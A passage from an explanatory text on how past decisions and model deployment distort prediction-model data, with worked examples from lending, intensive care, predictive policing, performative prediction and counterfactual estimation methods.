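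Mansouri gets narrower bounds by assuming that, among cases with the same features, the odds of the outcome in hidden and recorded cases differ by at most a factor of Γ. At Γ = 1, the odds are equal. In the loan example, Γ = 2 would put the risk of refused applicants between 2.6% and 9.5%, and the risk of all applicants between 3.8% and 7.3%. The true values are far outside these ranges, which would include them only if Γ were at least 6.3. It is useful to have the assumption stated explicitly, but the lender's records don't show how large Γ should be, so the lender has to choose it from outside knowledge.

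Some missing outcomes can still be found. A hospital may not know what happened to patients who later went elsewhere, but it could find out by linking its records to those of other hospitals. Mansouri shows how to choose which outcomes to look up when each search costs money. The best ones are the most uncertain and would most affect the model's largest errors, relative to the cost of finding them. In an experiment that hid known loan repayments and then revealed some of them, looking up about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, compared with 16% for a random choice. This method cannot help with loans that were never made, because they have no repayments to look up.

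### Evaluating a model for a new hospital

Selective labels often occur together with a covariate shift. Suppose a model has an average error of 0.1 for young patients and 0.3 for old ones. At the hospital that built it, 800 of 1,000 patients are young, and doctors order the test that reveals the outcome for half of the young patients and a tenth of the old ones. The average error among tested patients is 0.11. At another hospital, where half of the patients are old, the model's average error would be 0.20. Correcting the 0.11 estimate only for the missing tests gives 0.14, and correcting it only for the difference in age between the hospitals gives 0.13.

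Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, developed a method that makes both corrections before anyone uses the model at the new site. It needs the features of patients at both hospitals, but outcomes only from the first, and only for the patients whom doctors tested there. Let μ(*x*) be the model's expected error for tested patients with features *x* at the first hospital. The expected error at the new hospital is then

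ψ = average of μ(*x*) over the new hospital's patients

An estimate of μ may be wrong, so the method corrects it using its errors on tested patients, giving more weight to those who resemble untested patients or patients at the new hospital. Small mistakes in the separate estimates then largely cancel out.

The formula holds under four assumptions. First, among patients with the same features, whether doctors ordered the test must be unrelated to the outcome. Second, the relation between features and outcome must be the same at both hospitals. Third, every kind of patient must have had some chance of being tested. Fourth, no kind of patient can be vastly more common at the new hospital than at the old one. The data cannot confirm either of the first two assumptions.

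Ulichney and Coston tested the method on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive care admissions across the United States. They treated one typical hospital as the source and three hospitals with different mixes of age and ethnicity as new sites. In their first experiment, they used real patients' features but simulated the outcomes and the testing, so they knew the right answer. Their method had the least bias at all three new sites. Its overall error was among the lowest, although a method that corrected only for covariate shift did about as well at one site, and a method that corrected only for selective labels did about as well at another.

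In the second experiment, the outcomes were real results of four laboratory tests, including troponin, and were missing whenever doctors had not ordered the test. For another of the tests, which measures a marker of heart strain called BNP, the new method's estimate of the error at two of the new hospitals was much larger than the estimate from the source hospital's records. Nobody knows which estimate is right, because the untested patients have no results. The first assumption is also doubtful here, because the features were demographic details, facts about the admission and the type of unit, whereas a doctor who orders a troponin test is usually reacting to something more specific, such as chest pain. When Ulichney and Coston simulated an unrecorded factor of this kind, every method became more biased as the factor grew stronger, though theirs was among the best when the factor was weak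 or moderate.

### Predictive policing

In all these examples, someone else had already decided which outcomes to record. Predictive policing software can influence that decision. It uses crime records to predict where crime will occur, and the police send patrols there. Officers record the crimes they find, and those records become data for the next prediction.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac illustrated the danger in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), using the Oakland police department's drug crime records for 2010. They estimated from a national survey that drug use was spread widely across the city, but the police records were concentrated in a few neighbourhoods with mostly non-white and low-income residents. They then ran the records through a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold predictive policing software. The algorithm would have sent officers mostly to the same neighbourhoods,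 targeting Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents despite similar estimated drug use. When Lum and Isaac ran a further simulation, which assumed that patrols would raise recorded crime by 20% wherever they went, the algorithm's predictions for those places rose too.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and colleagues, 2018) explains the effect with an urn model from probability theory. The urn contains balls of two colours, each colour representing a district. Each day the police draw a ball at random, send a patrol to the matching district and put the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

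Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 8% of visits to district B, and the urn starts with ten balls of each colour. By these rates, district A has 56% of the crime (10/18). But each ball added for A sends more patrols there, which find more crime. Ignoring chance variation, A receives about 64% of patrols after 2,800 days and 76% after 44,000. Ensign and colleagues prove that A's share eventually approaches 100%, however small the difference in crime rates. With rates this similar, the process is so slow that a real police force would change its methods long before A's share got close to 100%.

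If the two districts have the same crime rate, the urn does not tend to correct a biased start. If past policing left 60 balls for A and 40 for B, A's expected share stays at 60%. This matches Oakland more closely than the runaway result does, because estimated drug use was similar across groups but the records differed.

The proposed correction is to give less weight to crimes found in the district that gets more patrols. The police add a ball for a crime found in A with a probability equal to B's share of the balls, and for a crime found in B with a probability equal to A's share. With A holding 64% of the balls, they would count 36% of the crimes found in A and 64% of those found in B. The extra patrols and the lower counting rate cancel out, so new balls arrive in the ratio 10 to 8 and A's share settles at 56%. The correction assumes that a patrol is equally good at finding crime in both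 districts, and it can't correct for the choices officers make once they get there. *Fair and Effective Policing for Neighborhood Safety* describes this problem in stop-and-frisk records, where officers' choices of whom to stop distort the apparent racial mix of offenders.

The loop may well be weaker in practice. Victims report many burglaries and car thefts whether or not a patrol is nearby, and Ensign and colleagues find that including reported crimes weakens the feedback. PredPol's software was aimed mainly at such crimes, whereas Lum and Isaac tested it on drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves.

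*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomized experiment in Los Angeles in which patrols followed the algorithm's map on some days and a human analyst's map on others. The share of arrests by racial and ethnic group did not differ significantly between the two. There were more arrests in the places the algorithm chose, but not after adjusting for the higher crime rate there. Two of the paper's three authors had co-founded PredPol. The trial is evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more skewed than the analysts did, but the analysts also worked from police records, so both maps could have had the same bias. The trial was also not designed to track how the records changed over years of patrols, which is where a feedback loop would show.

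## What happens when using the model changes the decisions?

Which crimes the police record depends on where they patrol. A prediction can also change the outcome, because people often act on it before the outcome happens. The prediction then looks wrong if their action prevents the predicted event, and right if their action helps to cause it.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of each. In one, a model warns that a patient with sepsis will probably develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure holds. The warning then counts as a false alarm, so more effective treatment makes the model appear less accurate.

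In the other example, a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model trained on old records predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The patient does not get ECMO and dies. Five years later, the hospital retrains the model on records in which no such patient received ECMO, and the predicted chance of survival falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital has no records that could show it.

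A bleak prediction tends to defeat itself if it brings a patient more of an effective treatment, and to fulfil itself if it brings less. Predictions can also fulfil themselves outside medicine. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a bank that charges applicants more interest when its model rates them as likely to default. The higher payments then make them more likely to default.

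Doctors' own forecasts can also come true in this way. According to *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest*, the most common cause of death among these patients is the withdrawal of life support because of a predicted poor recovery. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* examined 2,391 resuscitated patients who remained comatose, of whom 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. Independent experts reviewed those deaths and believed that 913 of the patients (64%) would have had a chance of recovery with continued treatment. Nobody can observe how many of them would actually have recovered. But a model trained on these records would learn to predict death for such patients, and its predictions would look accurate when tested on the same records.

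Some of the bleak forecasts were surely correct. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* separates forecasts that change the outcome from forecasts that change only how it comes about, as when doctors withdraw support from someone who would have died anyway. The two look the same in the records. Data from places where law, religion or culture rules out withdrawing treatment are less distorted. As another partial remedy, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. But the cases that keep full weight would include patients whom doctors treated despite a bleak prediction, and those doctors may have had unrecorded reasons for hope.

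### Harm that raises the AUC

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) worked out when a harmful model would still score well after deployment. In their simple setting, patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, and the mix of patients stays the same after deployment. The predicted outcome can be good, such as survival, or bad, such as a heart attack. Before deployment, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The researchers call a model harmful if deploying it makes outcomes worse for some group, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment.

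The main example concerns radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital has been treating all of them, but because radiotherapy has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in the example the treatment doesn't improve survival for patients with slow-growing ones. The hospital therefore ends up treating only the patients whose survival radiotherapy doesn't improve.

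With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, the result looks like this:

| | Slow-growing: survivors | Fast-growing: survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60 | 50 | 0.55 |
| Only slow-growing treated | 60 | 30 | 0.65 |

As in the blood-culture example, the AUC is the average of two shares, here the share of survivors with slow-growing tumours and the share of non-survivors with fast-growing ones. Before the change, that is (60/110 + 50/90) / 2, or 0.55. Afterwards it is (60/90 + 70/110) / 2, or 0.65. The model has improved by the usual measure even though 20 more patients have died.

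Van Amsterdam and colleagues list every combination of old and new policy in their setting:

| Before the model | After the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | Worse-prognosis group treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone treated | Only worse-prognosis group treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody treated | Better-prognosis group treated | Benefit | Harm |
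| Everyone treated | Only better-prognosis group treated | Harm | Benefit |

The AUC rises when the two groups' outcomes move further apart. A rise therefore means that the patients affected by the policy change did even worse if they were in the group with the worse prognosis, or even better if they were in the group with the better prognosis.

When doctors treat high-risk patients with something that works, the AUC falls, so a hospital that watched only the AUC might withdraw a useful model. When doctors treat only patients with a good outlook, and the treatment would help everyone, the AUC rises regardless of who was treated before. The hospital then has to know whether it extended treatment to some patients or took it away from others. Taking it away can happen, since prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, for example, are meant partly to spare patients with a poor outlook from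 aggressive treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

The researchers calculated outcomes for many combinations of risk and treatment effect to find out whether harmful self-fulfilling models require extreme conditions. Even among treatments that help on average, some models did harm while their AUC rose by more than 0.1. The treatment did not have to work much better in one group than in the other. In the tumour example, it would have been enough for radiotherapy to help both groups.

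### Calibration before and after

Checking calibration would have exposed the problem in the tumour example, because the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that, in their setting, a model calibrated on the historical data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group of patients, either the treatment policy did not change or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. This agrees with the earlier formula for the error of an ordinary model, which multiplies the change in policy by the effect of the action.

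They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions, which goes slightly too far. In their own example, if the hospital had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 60% and 50% and the model would have remained calibrated. A hundred patients would also have avoided the side effects, which was the purpose of the new policy. The theorem shows that using such a model did not change the outcome it predicts, but a treatment can have other harms and benefits.

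### Where the simple rules stop working

Few hospitals treat everyone or no one before they adopt a model. If doctors previously treated some patients in each group, a model can change the treatment of both groups, and a rise or fall in the AUC is no longer enough to tell whether the model does harm.

In an invented example, a hospital treats two illnesses. For each, it has 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk patients and has been treating a random half of each group. It then uses a model to choose whom to treat, and treats all the high-risk patients and none of the low-risk ones. For illness A, treatment lowers the risk of death from 40% to 20% in the high-risk group and from 10% to 6% in the low-risk group. For illness B, it lowers the risk from 32% to 28% in the high-risk group and from 15% to 1% in the low-risk group.

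| | High-risk deaths | Low-risk deaths | All deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model, either illness | 30 | 8 | 38 | 0.68 |
| After the model, illness A | 20 | 10 | 30 | 0.60 |
| After the model, illness B | 28 | 15 | 43 | 0.60 |

The AUC falls by the same amount in both cases, but using the model saves eight lives in one and leads to five more deaths in the other. The additional deaths occur with illness B because the patients in the most danger are not the ones treatment helps most.

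The calibration theorem also depends on a setting with only two kinds of patient, each with its own score. Real models often give the same score to patients who respond differently to treatment. Suppose two equally common kinds of patient both have a predicted risk of 20%, and the hospital starts to treat them all. If the treatment lowers the risk to 10% for one kind and raises it to 30% for the other, their average risk remains 20% and the model remains calibrated, although the new policy harms half of these patients.

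A weaker result still holds. If the mix of patients stays the same and the model is calibrated both times, the average outcome at each score cannot have changed. A loss of calibration shows only that something changed, and the cause could be good treatment, bad treatment or an outside trend, such as the safer surgery that probably affected EuroSCORE.

So neither measure can replace tracking patients' outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticize US and European regulators on this point. The regulators' guidance recommends monitoring medical AI after deployment, but mainly for predictive performance.

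### Monitoring a model that prevents what it predicts

A hospital needs to know whether its model's predictions are getting worse, but this is hard to measure if doctors keep preventing the predicted outcomes. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, used a simulation to test how far the measurements could go wrong. They started with a published hospital model whose AUC was 0.86 on real records. For patients who had an alarm but no treatment, they added simulated treatments, some of which prevented the bad outcome. As these treatments became more common and more effective, the AUC fell as low as 0.24, even though the predictions had not changed. It can fall so far below 0.5 because most of the remaining bad outcomes then happen to patients without an alarm.

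They also ran a fully artificial simulation with a million patients and 100 doctors. They measured sensitivity, the share of patients with the bad outcome who had an alarm, and positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms followed by the outcome. When the probability of treatment had risen by 0.16, the observed sensitivity was about 40% below its true value, and the observed PPV was about 65% below. A true sensitivity of 80% would then appear as 48%, and a true PPV of 40% would appear as 14%.

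Ansari and colleagues propose to correct the measurements by estimating what would have happened without the model. The key quantity is *M*, the change in the overall rate of bad outcomes that the model caused. It is negative if the model helped:

M = (effect of treatment × treatment rate now) − (effect of treatment × treatment rate before)

The effect of treatment here is its average effect on the patients who received it in each period. The corrected measures are then

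PPV = observed PPV − M / share of patients with an alarm

sensitivity = 1 − (rate of missed cases) / (observed outcome rate − M)

where the rate of missed cases is the share of all patients who have the outcome without an alarm.

Suppose a model sets off an alarm for 200 of 1,000 patients. Without the alarms, 80 of those 200 would deteriorate, and so would 20 of the other 800, so the model's true PPV is 40% and its true sensitivity is 80%. Because of the alarms, doctors treat 200 patients instead of 100, and treatment lowers a patient's risk by 30 percentage points. The 100 extra treatments prevent 30 cases among the patients with alarms, so the hospital sees 50 cases in that group instead of 80. The observed PPV is therefore 50/200, or 25%, and the observed sensitivity is 50/70, or 71%. Here *M* is −0.06 + 0.03 = −0.03. The corrected PPV is 0.25 + 0.03/0.2, or 40%, and the corrected sensitivity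 is 1 − 0.02/0.10, or 80%.

The correction needs an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, which requires a record of everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. If the hospital in the example believed that treatment lowers risk by 40 points instead of 30, it would calculate a PPV of 45%. The error grows with the number of extra treatments per alarm. When a resource is fixed, such as beds in a full intensive care unit, a model changes who gets treatment more than how many people get it, so Ansari and colleagues expect little bias from unmeasured confounding.

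The method also assumes that the model affects outcomes only through its alarms. If doctors worry less about patients without an alarm, more of those patients may deteriorate, and the formulas will count them as the model's misses. The method covers only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient, so it does not fit Epic's first sepsis model, for example, which kept updating each patient's score.

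The corrected estimates closely tracked the true values in the simulations. But the simulated doctors ignored signs that were missing from the model's inputs, so the simulations did not test what happens when doctors base treatment on something only they can see. That is probably the most common way for the main assumption to fail.

### Withholding predictions and randomizing hospitals

A hospital can avoid that assumption by hiding the model's output for a random sample of patients. Doctors treat those patients without seeing the predictions, and the hospital later compares the predictions with what happened. In the example, suppose the hospital sees 10,000 patients a year and hides the output for 1,000 of them. About 200 of those would have hidden alarms, enough to estimate the PPV with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 33% to 47%. Hiding the alarms would also result in about 30 cases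 of deterioration that showing them would have prevented.

Ansari and colleagues object to this drawback. They add that once doctors routinely use a model, a patient without its output may unfairly receive fewer resources. The objection is strongest when there is already good evidence that the model helps. Before then, nobody knows whether patients are better off with the output or without it.

A cluster-randomized trial assigns the model to some hospitals, wards or teams at random and compares their patients with patients in the rest. Van Amsterdam et al. and Balcarcel et al. both favour such trials because they measure whether using the model improves outcomes, regardless of how its AUC changes. Randomizing whole teams also reduces the risk that doctors apply what they learned from one patient's alarm to another patient whose alarm is hidden.

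Balcarcel and colleagues point out that these trials are expensive and can take years. By the end, the patients and treatments may have changed enough to make the model outdated, and the result may not apply to other hospitals. Running a trial for every update would be impractical. But besides evaluating one version of the model, a trial provides an estimate of *M* from the difference in outcomes between its two arms. A hospital could put that estimate into the correction formulas instead of estimating the effect of treatment from its own records. The estimate would stay useful as long as doctors kept responding to the alarms in the same way.

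### Stable and optimal models

When a model's predictions no longer match the outcomes, the usual response is to retrain it on recent data. But if the model caused the mismatch by changing people's decisions, the retrained model will change them again. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative prediction and give it a general mathematical form. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I promise", performs an action rather than describing one.

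Let θ stand for the parameters of a model, and let D(θ) be the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people use that model. The function D is called the distribution map. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. When it is not, "the best model" can have two meanings:

- A model θ* is stable if no other model has a lower average error on D(θ*), the data that θ* itself produces. Retraining a stable model leaves it unchanged.
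- A model is optimal if its average error on the data it produces is lower than the error of any other model on the data that *that* model would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose one kind of coin lands heads 70% of the time when the model predicts 50%, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises the true chance by 0.2 points. A second kind mirrors the first, with a 30% chance of heads when the model predicts 50%. If the model predicts 70% for the first kind, the chance of heads rises to 74%, so the prediction is wrong. A model retrained on those results predicts 74%, which raises the chance to 74.8%, and further retraining leads to a stable prediction of 75%.

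The optimal model predicts 83%, although such coins then land heads only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. The exaggerated prediction makes the coins more predictable, which lowers the error by more than the poor calibration raises it. A bank would do the equivalent if it charged risky applicants so much that their defaults became easier to predict. A low error on the resulting data therefore doesn't show whether the model did any good.

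Optimal models are also harder to find than stable ones. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a developer can use the data a model produces to check whether it is stable. To check whether it is optimal, the developer would need to know how people would respond to every other model.

### Why retraining may never settle

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Their condition is

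εβ / γ < 1

Here ε limits how far the data distribution can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The number γ describes how sharply the error curves upward around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the error changes as the data or the parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, the distance at least halves each round. If it is 1 or more, retraining still settles in some cases, but Perdomo and colleagues construct others in which it never does.

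A one-number model shows why. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of death without the model, and doctors do more for them when the model predicts a higher risk. Each percentage point of predicted risk leads to care that lowers the true risk by half a point in a hospital with a weak response, and by a full point in a hospital with a strong response. Each hospital retrains the model every year on the previous year's deaths.

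| Predicted risk | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak response | 40% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 27.5% | 26.7% |
| Strong response | 40% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 40% | Never settles |

In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) prove that whenever higher scores lead to more intervention and each new model replaces the last, successive predictions for each kind of patient land alternately above and below a single stable prediction. They either converge on it or end up switching between two values. The paper compares this to flu vaccination. A high predicted risk leads to widespread vaccination, the next year's data show little flu, and a model fitted to those data makes vaccination look unnecessary.

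Retraining can also settle on a model that is bad for patients. In the weak-response hospital, the first model predicts a 40% risk, and the care it prompts lowers the actual risk to 20%. The stable model predicts 26.7% and is perfectly calibrated, but it prompts less care, so 26.7% of patients die. The hospital would have saved more lives by keeping the original model, even though it appeared to overestimate the risk by a factor of two. It would also have spent more on care, but Liley and colleagues show that repeated retraining does not in general find the best use of a limited budget either. The ECMO model that predicts no chance of survival is also stable, because nobody in that group receives ECMO, nobody survives, and retraining returns the same prediction.

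Thresholds can remove the stable point, so that no prediction is correct once people act on it. Suppose the hospital treats these patients only if their predicted risk of death is at least 20%, and treatment lowers their actual risk from 40% to 10%. Any prediction of 20% or more then leads to treatment and a 10% death rate, while any lower prediction leads to no treatment and a 40% death rate.

Even here, updating the model in small steps gives a kind of stability. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a result by Farina and Perdomo about "no-regret" algorithms, whose average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If a developer uses one, a random draw from all the models deployed so far is approximately stable, however those models change the data. In the threshold example, the prediction would hover around 20%, and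 the hospital would treat these patients about two-thirds of the time. This may meet the definition of stability, but a doctor would struggle to defend treating identical patients differently from one month to the next.

### Outside changes and strong feedback

Real data change for other reasons too. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two sources of change in one formula:

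Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) · D(θ) + αₜ · Pₜ

At time *t*, a share αₜ of the data comes from a distribution Pₜ that the model does not affect, and the rest responds to the model as before. If α is constant, the condition for retraining to work becomes (1 − α)εβ/γ < 1, which is easier to meet.

For example, if the strong-response hospital pools its records with those of an equally large hospital that does not use the model, the model's predictions stop swinging between 40% and 0% and settle at 26.7%. That figure is wrong for both hospitals, because the risk is 40% where doctors do not use the model and 13.3% where they do. If Pₜ keeps changing, the stable model keeps moving, and the retrained model always lags behind it. Lee and Zrnic's bound on the accumulated extra error grows with the total distance the stable model moves.

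Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can settle even when the feedback is strong. He assumes that the average outcome is the sum of a "stable signal", which does not depend on the model, and a part proportional to the model's prediction. Retraining then settles if a large enough penalty is placed on the size of the predictions. In the strong-response hospital, a suitable penalty makes the prediction settle at 13.3%, but the actual risk is 26.7%. If the feedback is equally strong for every kind of case, the predictions keep the right proportions to one another, but they must be corrected before they can be used as probabilities.

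Hardt also shows how to work out the stable signal from three successive models. Suppose the weak-response hospital has lost its early records and knows only that its last three models predicted 20%, 30% and 25%. Each model predicts the death rate seen under the previous one, so the rate was 30% when the model predicted 20%, and 25% when the model predicted 30%. Each extra point of prediction must therefore lower the risk by half a point. Without any prediction, the death rate would have been 30% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%.

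This would be an easy way to recover what the risk was before the model came into use, but it works only if the response is proportional and nothing else has changed. Hardt notes that the calculation no longer isolates the feedback when there is also outside drift. Even a correct answer would give the risk under the doctors' earlier habits, which may differ greatly from the risk without treatment.

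Liley and colleagues suggest more direct ways to update a model safely. The simplest is to leave a random group of patients without scores and train the next model on them. This raises the same ethical problem as hiding the output to monitor accuracy. Another is to keep the old model and add the new one as a second step. Doctors act on the old score first, and the new score then estimates the remaining risk, so they use the new score under the same conditions that produced its training data. But each update adds another step, and in some of the researchers' examples the predictions became chaotic.

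### Evidence from deployed models

Most of these results come from theory and simulation, and researchers have rarely measured the feedback in a working system. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, tracked two models in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. In the last year of the study, the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions may have begun to fall. Davis and colleagues point out that this could mean either better care or worse calibration, and the ratio alone is not enough to tell which.

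The other model predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one case. The median jumped to 136 from February 2021, when the hospital started using the model on a much broader group of patients. Within the original group, it rose only to 22. That small change gives no sign that the warnings were preventing a large share of cases. However, better prevention could have gone unnoticed if the warnings also led staff to ask about suicidal thoughts more often and so record more of them.

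In Scotland, a model called SPARRA predicts emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a risk in replacing the model's third version with a fourth. Family doctors could already see the third version's scores and act on them, so the data used to train the fourth may include patients whose risk fell because of those actions. If the fourth version gives these patients lower scores as a result, their doctors might stop the care that was keeping them out of hospital.

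Wisconsin's public schools used a model from 2012 to 2023 to predict which students would fail to graduate on time. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that the state gave schools no instructions on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues evaluated nearly a decade of data and found that the model ranked students accurately by risk. They also found that it may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but they could not rule out that it had no effect. If it had none, the missing records would make it hard to tell whether the schools ignored the scores or gave students help that did not work.

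## Can a model be trained so that it does not depend on the old policy?

A developer can remove much of the old policy's influence if the records show what people did, what they knew when they did it, and how some cases of every kind turned out under the action being considered. The Wisconsin records are not good enough for this. With better records, a developer can try to estimate what would happen under a stated action or policy. Statisticians call this a prediction under intervention.

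### Choosing what the prediction should assume

The developer first has to choose the action or policy that the prediction should assume. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2023) describes situations that call for different choices. A hospital that adopts a model from a place with different treatment habits needs the risk under its own habits. A doctor advising a patient needs the risk under each available treatment. To find out who needs statins, a developer has to predict the risk if nobody starts taking them, even though some people in the data did.

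The choice has to match something in the records. "Without intensive care" could mean none today or none during the whole stay. Consistency means that a patient's recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the action received. It becomes doubtful when one entry in the records covers several different treatments, which Boyer and colleagues think is particularly likely in electronic health records. Consistency can also fail if treating one patient affects another, for instance by taking the last bed.

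If consistency and positivity hold and there is no unmeasured confounder, a developer can estimate the chosen risk by modeling either the decision makers' choices or what happens to the cases.

### Inverse-probability weighting

Weighting uses the patients who received an action to represent similar patients who did not. The developer fits the model only to patients who received action *a* and weights each one by 1/π(*a* | *x*), where π(*a* | *x*) is the estimated share of patients with features *x* who received *a*.

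In the invented hospital, only 50 of 1,000 asthmatics stayed out of intensive care, so each of the 50 gets a weight of 20. Fifteen of them died, which counts as 300 deaths among 1,000 asthmatics and recovers the 30% risk. Of the 1,000 other patients, 800 stayed out, so each gets a weight of 1.25. Their 96 deaths count as 120, or 12%. Across all 2,000 patients, the risk without intensive care is therefore 21%. The raw death rate among the 850 patients who stayed out is only 13%, because so few of them had asthma.

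Despite the 20-fold weight, the 30% estimate still rests on only 50 patients, so its standard error is about 6.5 percentage points. If all 1,000 asthmatics had stayed out of intensive care, it would have been about 1.4 points. One more death among the 50 would raise the estimate by two points. Statisticians often summarise this loss of precision as an effective sample size, the square of the total weight divided by the total of the squared weights. For the 850 patients here, it is about 188. If the doctors had kept only five asthmatics out of intensive care, each would have a weight of 200.

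The same method can estimate the result of a new policy π′ that still sends some patients to intensive care. Each patient's weight is then π′(*a* | *x*)/π(*a* | *x*). Suppose the hospital plans to send 20% of asthmatics to intensive care instead of 95%. Asthmatics in the records who went there get a weight of 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, and the others get a weight of 0.8/0.05, or 16. The 76 deaths among those who went count as 16, and the 15 deaths among the others count as 240. The total of 256 matches the earlier calculation, and the hospital can compute it before trying the policy.

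### The g-formula

The g-formula, which the epidemiologist James Robins introduced in 1986, does not use a model of how decision makers chose their actions. For a single decision, the developer estimates the risk for each kind of patient under the action being evaluated, then averages over all patients, including those who received a different action. In the example, half the patients have a risk of 30% and half have a risk of 12%, so the average is again 21%.

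The method is more useful when people make several decisions, each depending on how the last one turned out. Suppose doctors leave 1,000 patients untreated on day one. By day two, 400 of them have low oxygen and 600 have normal oxygen. The doctors treat 300 of those with low oxygen and nobody else. Of the 100 untreated patients with low oxygen, 30 die, and so do 30 of the 600 with normal oxygen.

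A doctor on day one wants to know the risk if a patient never gets treatment. Of the 700 who never did, 60 died, or 8.6%. That figure is too low, because the doctors removed most of the sicker patients from the group. Day-two oxygen would explain the difference, but the doctor cannot use it as an input on day one because nobody has measured it yet. The g-formula averages over its possible values *l*:

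risk = Σₗ p(l | x, a₁) · p(death | x, a₁, l, a₂)

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the actions on the two days, both "no treatment". The calculation gives 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%. Longer periods add one factor for each step in the patient's condition. The g-formula omits the factors for the doctors' decisions, which the probability of the recorded data would include. In practice, developers usually fit a model for each step and then simulate many patients, setting the treatment themselves each time. Weighting gives the same answer here by counting each of the 100 untreated patients with low oxygen four times.

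Weighting needs a good model of the doctors' choices, while the g-formula needs a good model of the illness. When positivity is weak, a developer who uses weighting can see the problem in the extreme weights, but the g-formula can still give a prediction that looks precise, even for patients who always got the treatment. *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (2025) calls such a prediction "pure extrapolation" because it comes from the model's assumptions and not from any data.

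A doubly robust method combines the two, and gives the right answer with enough data if either model is correct. It starts with the outcome model's prediction and adds the weighted average of that model's errors on patients who received the action. For example, the simple logistic regression put the risk for asthmatics outside intensive care at about 23%, which would mean 11.5 deaths among the 50, but 15 died. With a weight of 20, the 3.5 extra deaths become 70 per 1,000, or seven percentage points, which raises the estimate to 30%. If the outcome model had already been right, its errors would have cancelled out, whatever weight the 50 shared. But the method can't correct for a confounder that is missing from both models.

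### A confounder known in training but missing in use

Sometimes the training records contain a confounder that the finished model cannot use. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) studies this situation, where "runtime" means when someone uses the model. Its main example is a child welfare hotline, where workers decide which reports to investigate partly from what a caller tells them, but the software cannot analyse the call in time for a risk score. A developer may also have to leave out race for legal or ethical reasons, even if it influenced past decisions.

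Developers often drop such a feature before training, which makes it an unmeasured confounder. In the earlier example of non-asthmatics with hidden severity, the model predicted a 10% risk without intensive care, when the true risk was 12%.

Now suppose that the training data include severity, but future users will not know it. Coston and colleagues propose training in two stages. The first model uses severity and learns that 4% of mild cases and 20% of severe cases die without intensive care. The developer applies it to all 1,000 patients, including those who went to intensive care. The second model is trained to predict these estimates from the permitted inputs alone. Because half of the patients are severe cases, it predicts 12%. Guessing severity from the other inputs at the time of use would not help a model trained in one stage, because the guess adds no information.

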